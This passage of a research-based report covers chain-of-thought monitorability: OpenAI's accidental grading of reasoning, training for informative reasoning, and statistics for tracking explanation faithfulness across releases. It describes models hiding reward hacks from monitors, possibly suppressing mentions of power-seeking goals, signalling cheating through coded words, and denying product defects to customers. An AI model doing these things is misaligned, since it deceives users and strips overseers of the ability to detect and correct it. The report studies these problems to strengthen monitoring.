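OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effects. Access to the CoT had no easily measured effect on the grades, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the exposure had not affected its score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

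Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, saying that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern. The remaining concern is about rare statements that a general score would miss. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million training attempts, and the grader had marked it down only for those. The model might have learned to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would have stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

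Even a weak effect on the grader could matter because companies train these models on such a large scale. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that access to the CoT had changed 1% of the affected grades. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the changed grades could have covered up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI points to experiments that put pressure on CoTs without substantially changing the properties it measured. Nearly all of these experiments put pressure on more samples than were affected in any release. Redwood replies that a rare admission of bad intentions might disappear faster than those properties change.

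Both of Redwood's posts suggest that accidental exposure may matter less than ordinary spillover. In the post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between their CoT and output. If he is right, a developer could fix every error in its reward code and still lose much of the CoT's value.

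### Training for more informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability instead of only protecting it, and they have published the most detailed evidence for this view. In earlier work, rewarding a model when a monitor judged it correctly produced only limited and inconsistent gains, and this approach can teach the model to satisfy that particular monitor. Anwar and colleagues instead reward chains of thought that carry information about what the model goes on to do, using no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

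With P for the prompt, C for the CoT and A for the answer, the objective is the conditional mutual information I(A; C | P), which measures how much the CoT reduces uncertainty about the answer beyond what the prompt already reveals. To estimate it, Anwar and colleagues sample n CoTs and answers for the same prompt and give each pair the reward

rᵢ = (1/|Aᵢ|) × [log p(Aᵢ | P, Cᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(Aᵢ | P, Cₖ))]

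where |Aᵢ| is the length of the answer in tokens. The reward is high if the answer is much more likely after its own CoT than after a typical CoT for that prompt. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT, and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the CoT had been so vague that all four probabilities were the same, the reward would have been 0. The method also caps the highest quarter of rewards, so that training concentrates on the less informative CoTs.

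A model could earn this reward with a private code. It might begin its CoT with "Well" before cheating and "So" before writing an honest program. The first word would then predict the model's behaviour perfectly, but it would be useless to a monitor without the code. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues constrain the distribution of answers for a given prompt and CoT to stay close to the original model's, as measured by the χ² divergence. If "Well" did not lead to cheating before, the model is now penalised for giving it that meaning.

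They applied the method to the Qwen model that had learned to hide its hacks. The table shows averages over several training runs, except for the first row, which describes the starting checkpoint.

| Further training | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks caught | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative CoTs, no constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
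| Informative CoTs, with constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Longer CoTs | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Without the constraint, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks, up from 1.4%, but it also flagged 20.1% of the other programs. At these rates, only about a quarter of its alerts would be correct. The training also made the model's programs worse, since about 69% of them were neither hacks nor correct solutions.

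With the constraint, the monitor caught fewer of the hacks (37.4%) but flagged only 3.9% of the other programs, so more than three quarters of its alerts would be correct. The model also wrote more than four times as many correct programs as before the training. Rewarding longer CoTs had little effect on detection, so length alone can't explain the gain.

OpenAI's monitorability score, the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, would rank these two versions in the opposite order, with about 0.44 for the version without the constraint and 0.36 for the version with it. A developer who released the higher-scoring version would choose the one without the constraint, which usually failed at its task and mostly raised false alarms.

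The improvement with the constraint came partly from better behaviour, not just more open reasoning. The researchers swapped CoTs between the models and found that the trained model wrote more correct programs mainly because its CoTs were better, and the original model would also have turned those CoTs into correct code. The remaining hacks were easier to detect, but they may not be comparable with those that disappeared, so the rise from 1.4% to 37.4% doesn't measure how much more open the model became about the same hacks.

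The method worked in other settings too. After training with the constraint, the customer-support model denied product defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations instead of 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials instead of 39.5%. For the model with shortened CoTs, the training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6%. Scores of this kind can depend heavily on the judge, but three different language models measured nearly the same improvement on the science questions, between 0.18 and 0.19 points.

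Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the CoTs had become more faithful. For the programming and customer-support models, cutting the CoT short changed the outcome more than before, and the outcome agreed more often with what the CoT said. On three sets of harmful requests, monitorability improved without a matching gain in faithfulness. Monitors became better at predicting whether a response would be safe, but the measured influence of the CoT on the response did not increase.

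The objective rewards a CoT for distinguishing between the different answers a model might give to the same prompt, which leaves a gap that would matter to a bank. If an applicant's ethnicity led the model to give the same low rating on every attempt, that rating would be equally likely after every CoT. The reward would be zero whether or not the CoT mentioned ethnicity, so the training would do nothing to reveal the bias.

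Anwar and colleagues say further work has to establish whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion. They also acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to selectively conceal its reasoning.

### Whether to train on these signals at all

The simplest policy is never to train on explanation signals. It assumes that developers can keep training pressure off explanations despite spillover, inherited habits and faulty reward code, and that a chain of thought will stay informative if developers leave it alone. The second assumption has become weaker as models have learned to do more without written reasoning.

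The alternative is to train on some signals and hold others back to check the result. Anthropic has already changed its training to improve the faithfulness and monitorability of its models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also oppose an unconditional ban on supervising the reasoning. They suggest a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability if supervision made a model much better aligned, though they consider it far from clear that it would.

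This approach works only if a model can't learn to satisfy the training signal in a way that also makes the held-out signals misleading. The finding that concealment can generalise to unseen tasks counts against this. The held-out signals must also be sensitive enough to detect rare but important omissions, and Redwood doubts that OpenAI's monitorability score is. Developers must also not keep adjusting the model until the held-out signals look good. Anthropic says it never trains against its main monitors but does act on what they find, so it tries to fix the cause of a problem and tests the fix on separate data.

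Rewarding a model for a monitor's verdict can directly teach it concealment, so the case against doing so is strong. The case against all training for monitorability is weaker, since the method of Anwar and colleagues improved detection by monitors not used in the training. A developer who wrongly leaves the CoT alone may lose monitorability that training could have preserved, but direct tests will often show the decline, as they did for Astra. By contrast, wrongly training on a signal may raise its score while the explanations get worse.

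## How to keep the measurements comparable over time

A signal that developers keep out of training can reveal a decline only if its scores are comparable from one release to the next. The procedure is similar for attributions, written reasoning and probes. An operator holds everything constant except what it wants to study, and measures how much the score varies even when that doesn't change.

### Fixing the cases and the scorer

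The operator first needs a reference set, a fixed collection of cases that it scores every time. The bank might use 2,000 past loan applications to score feature attributions, several hundred questions with planted hints to score chains of thought, and a mix of harmless and harmful prompts to score a probe. A random sample may contain almost no applicants from a rare group, so the bank should add cases from the groups it worries about.

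The scorer is everything that turns a case into a number, such as an explainer with its background data or a judge with its instructions. It needs a version record as detailed as the model's. Young's comparison of judges gives the exact release of Claude Sonnet 4, the random seed and the dates of the runs. It also reports that the panel of three language models received at most 4,000 characters of each reasoning text. That limit is easy to leave out, but it could create a false trend. If the next model writes longer reasoning, more of its acknowledgements will fall outside the part the panel receives, and its score will drop.

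The operator should also store the raw explanations so that it can rescore them later, and it should write down its rule for raising an alarm before it sees any results. In their study of probes, Shire and Kim similarly registered predictions in advance and published all 137 registry entries, including the predictions that failed.

### Finding the noise floor

AI systems often give different outputs for the same input, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The operator therefore runs the whole measurement repeatedly on an unchanged model to find the noise floor, which is the spread of the results. These runs should vary whatever will vary in practice, such as the random seed and server load, because reusing one seed can make the noise look smaller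 than it is.

Suppose 20 runs on 500 hint cases give an average faithfulness rate of 40%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.4, or 2.0 points, so a 2-point fall after an update is weak evidence of a real change. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.9 points.

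### A fall from 40% to 35%

Now suppose the bank updates its model and the rate falls from 40% to 35%. If the two rates came from separate samples of 500 cases, the usual test would divide the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.40 − 0.35) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.6

Here 0.375 is the average of the two rates. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time, so the bank has no good reason to raise an alarm.

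If both versions answered the *same* 500 questions, the bank can compare the verdicts question by question.

| | New version acknowledges the hint | New version doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Old version acknowledged the hint | 140 | 60 |
| Old version didn't | 35 | 265 |

The verdict stayed the same for 405 questions. It changed for the other 95, with 60 acknowledgements lost and 35 gained. If the update had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare judges, measures how lopsided the changes are:

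z = (60 − 35) / √(60 + 35) ≈ 2.6

Chance would produce a result this lopsided only about 1% of the time. The same 5-point fall now justifies an investigation, because the paired test removes the variation between easy and hard questions. The true fall could still plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points.

Pairing doesn't always help this much. If the bank had lost 120 acknowledgements and gained 95, the rate would also have fallen by 5 points, but z would be only 1.7.

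With enough cases, the test can also detect differences too small to matter. Young's judges differed by just 2.9 points on hints about an automated grader, but with 2,829 cases the difference was statistically significant (z ≈ 3.6). The bank should therefore decide in advance how large a fall matters.

With planted hints, the paired test can use only questions on which *both* versions switched to the hinted answer. If only the old version switched on a question, that question drops out, and the number of questions lost this way has to be reported.

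### Running old and new side by side

When the model, explainer or judge changes, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same cases before retiring the old one. If two of these change at once, the operator also needs an intermediate run with only one of them changed.

| Model | Judge | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40% |
| New | Old | 35% |
| New | New | 28% |

With the middle row, the bank can attribute 5 points of the 12-point fall to its new model and record the other 7 as the offset between the judges, instead of blaming the model for the whole fall.

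Because judges can disagree more about one model than another, this offset may be wrong for the next release. Rescoring the stored reasoning with the new judge is safer and can be cheap. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 cases, or about half a cent each. At that price, the bank could rescore 500 cases from each of ten past releases for about $24.

The same method works for attributions. A bank that replaces SageMaker's ranking check with its own could run both for several months on the same model and applicants. If a supplier hosts the model, the bank has to do this before the supplier withdraws the old version.

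### Planting cases with known answers

A flat line may mean that the measurement has stopped working. To test for this, the operator adds cases for which it already knows the correct result. For an attribution monitor, it could delete one important input from half the records in a copy of the data and check that the monitor detects the change. For a judge, it could use reasoning texts that people have labelled by whether they acknowledge a hint. Because those texts never change, any shift in the judge's verdicts on them must come from the judge itself.

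Shire and Kim show why a probe should be checked with planted harmful cases as well as harmless ones. They simulated an attacker who controls a model update and uses it to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack reduced detection in three of five attempts. Neither the AUC nor a check using stored harmless prompts detected the drop, but a set of labelled harmful prompts from all three categories did each time. Shire and Kim added the check with harmful prompts after they had seen the attack succeed, so its result is weaker evidence than those of their registered tests. The check also depends on having planted prompts from the category that the attacker chooses.

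### Refreshing some cases and holding others back

A reference set loses value if its contents leak into training data. Young's questions come from two public benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, which any developer's training data might include. A model that has memorised an answer may ignore a hint that points to a different answer, so contamination can change its faithfulness score as well as its accuracy score.

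The operator can replace part of the set each year, but the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Suppose the bank replaces 100 of its 500 questions, and the current model acknowledges hints in 30% of the outgoing questions and 45% of the incoming ones. The overall rate rises by 3 points even though the model hasn't changed. The bank therefore has to run the current model on both groups and record the difference.

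A better method is to write several years' worth of cases at the start, divide them at random into batches, and keep the later batches sealed. A model should then score the same on every batch, apart from chance variation. If a new model does much better on the old cases than on a newly opened batch, the old cases have probably leaked.

Some cases should also stay out of training and release decisions, because choosing the model that scores best on a set of cases inflates its score on them. One team could keep these cases, test only the version that the company has already chosen, and report only the total score. Similarly, companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), an EU code for developers of general-purpose AI models, agree not to train on independent evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission.

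However, a measure that could never affect any decision would waste money. A reasonable compromise is to investigate bad results but not use results to choose between candidate models. If developers have revised the model several times in response to the results, the operator should open a new batch.

### Control charts

Testing each month's point separately at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm about once every 20 months when the model hasn't changed. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, instead sets limits for the whole series. Its centre line is the average of the baseline runs, and its limits are usually three standard deviations above and below that line.

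With the bank's average of 40% and standard deviation of 1.4 points, the limits are 35.8% and 44.2%, so a result of 35% triggers an alarm. This is stronger evidence than the paired test gives, because the centre line comes from 20 runs instead of one. If the noise is normally distributed, an unchanged model will cross a limit about once in 370 measurements, or once in 31 years on a monthly chart.

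The price of so few false alarms is slowness. If the true rate fell by 1.4 points and stayed there, the chart would take 44 months on average to react. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (40 − xₜ)/1.4 − 0.5)

Here xₜ is the percentage rate in month t, and the operator raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. A lasting fall of 1.4 points adds about 0.5 to S each month, so it triggers the alarm after roughly 10 months. If a second sum tracks rises, false alarms occur about once in 465 measurements. A CUSUM is therefore well suited to detecting incremental drift.

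Limits calculated from repeated runs on a fixed set are too narrow for live traffic, which also varies with seasons and marketing campaigns. For a live chart, the bank should calculate the limits from past months with no known faults.

### Watching many features at once

Suppose the bank charts 50 features separately and tests each one at the 5% level every month. Even if nothing changes, it should expect 2.5 false alerts a month, with a 92% chance of at least one. Three-standard-deviation limits reduce this to between one and two false alerts a year. For a model with 1,000 features, like Meta's advertising model, the same limits would still give about three false alerts at every check.

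The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of features. Each of the 50 features is then tested at the 0.1% level, which requires a z of about 3.3. The fall with a z of 2.6 would no longer trigger an alarm, so this correction can hide real changes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. Each feature's p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if nothing had happened. The procedure sorts the 50 features' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/50, and raises an alert for each of the first k features. If ten features have p-values just under 0.01, all ten trigger alerts, while under Bonferroni none would. The procedure aims to keep the average share of alerts that are false to at most 5%, and it works well when one fault affects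 many inputs.

Better still, the bank could choose two or three main measures in advance and look at individual features only after one of those measures triggers an alarm, much as Meta does.

### Why live traffic is not enough

A score from live traffic depends on both the model and the requests users send. Suppose half of the bank's requests are simple and half are complex, and the model's faithfulness rate is 60% on simple requests and 20% on complex ones. The overall rate is 40%. A chart of the overall rate would show the same fall to 35% whether complex requests grew to 62.5% of the total or the mix stayed the same and the model got 5 points worse on both kinds.

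An explanation-quality score can change because the explanations changed or because the requests did. Charting each kind of request separately accounts for changes in the mix of requests, but requests can also become harder within a category. A fixed reference set removes this ambiguity because its cases don't change.

| Fixed set | Live sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Moves | The users or the live data have changed |
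| Moves | Steady | The model or scorer has changed on cases that are rare in live traffic, or two live changes have cancelled out |
| Moves | Moves | The model or scorer has changed, and the users may have too |
| Steady | Steady | Nothing has changed, or neither sample covers the change |

The bank can also run a sample of recent live requests through both the old and new models. Both models get the same requests, so any systematic difference between the results comes from the model, and the comparison covers the cases that users now send. Real requests don't contain planted hints, so to test faithfulness the bank would have to add hints to copies of the requests and run them outside the live service.

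A fixed test set can't replace live samples. Rao and colleagues note that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. A model may also write differently if its prompts look like a test.

### What official guidance asks for

None of the three main official documents requires anyone to measure explanation quality.

The NIST report, published in March 2026, describes problems and sets no requirements. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Explanation quality fits best under human factors, which covers whether a system is transparent to people. The report calls best practices and validated methods still "nascent", and lists how often to monitor as an open question.

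The EU's AI Act does require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and to evaluate whether they still meet the Act's requirements (*Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk). The high-risk category includes systems that assess creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The bank's default model is therefore high-risk, but a card-fraud detector like the one Ozechi studied is not.

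The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which need not include producing accurate explanations of itself. The technical documentation must include an assessment of the measures that help users interpret the system's outputs, and must record the system's version and its relation to earlier versions. A bank could reasonably measure fidelity to support that assessment, but the Act prescribes no explanation metric.

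Sources disagree about when the monitoring duties begin. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones three sections of Chapter III but not Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly gives 2 August 2026 as the date for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the related duty to report serious incidents starts later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

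The wording supports the earlier date, but the difference may matter little in practice. The rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk, and the requirements against which a provider must check its system, apply only from 2 December 2027. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes as voluntary. Banks can build these duties into the monitoring systems that financial law already requires.

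The code of practice, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, comes closest to requiring a series of measurements. Developers can comply with the law in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission has been able to enforce the law for these models since 2 August 2026. A developer that follows the code sends the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model. It updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and includes a dated list of changes. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to serious risks, with the scoring method, a comparison across model versions and at least five random samples from each evaluation.

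The code also lists chains of thought that have become less legible to people as an example of information the AI Office may need. Constantin (2026) is only partly right to say, in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, that the code turns the 2025 request for monitorability reports into a filing to the AI Office. The code creates the filing, but a developer could describe a loss of legibility in words, without a score that anyone could compare with the next release.

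### Costs and the ageing of a frozen set

The judge is a small part of the cost. At the price Young paid, judging 20 baseline runs of 500 cases would cost about $48. Producing the explanations can take far more computation. If one SHAP run over 9,000 cases takes 24 hours, as it did for Hwang and colleagues, 20 repeats would take a graphics processor 20 days. The bank also has to pay people to label planted cases and to keep old models and explainers working long enough for side-by-side runs.

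The main objection to a frozen set is that it becomes less representative as models and uses change. The bank may learn little from 2024 applications about a loan product launched in 2026. Hint tests also lose precision because newer models follow fewer wrong hints. If hints still change a model's answer on only 100 of the 500 questions, the standard error of a 35% faithfulness rate grows from 2.1 to 4.8 points. Shire and Kim cite a similar problem with probes in a concurrent study, where resetting a threshold on harmless prompts restored the false-alarm rate only when those prompts came from the population for which the operator had validated the threshold.

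Despite this objection, a frozen set can still show whether explanations of the same cases have changed, and live samples can show how well the model explains the cases it gets today. Refreshing the set slows its ageing, but every replacement adds error to comparisons with much earlier results. If each yearly offset has a standard error of 2 points, the sum of five has a standard error of about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the fall in the worked example. By then the bank would do better to start a new series, run it alongside the old one for a while, and mark the break on the chart.
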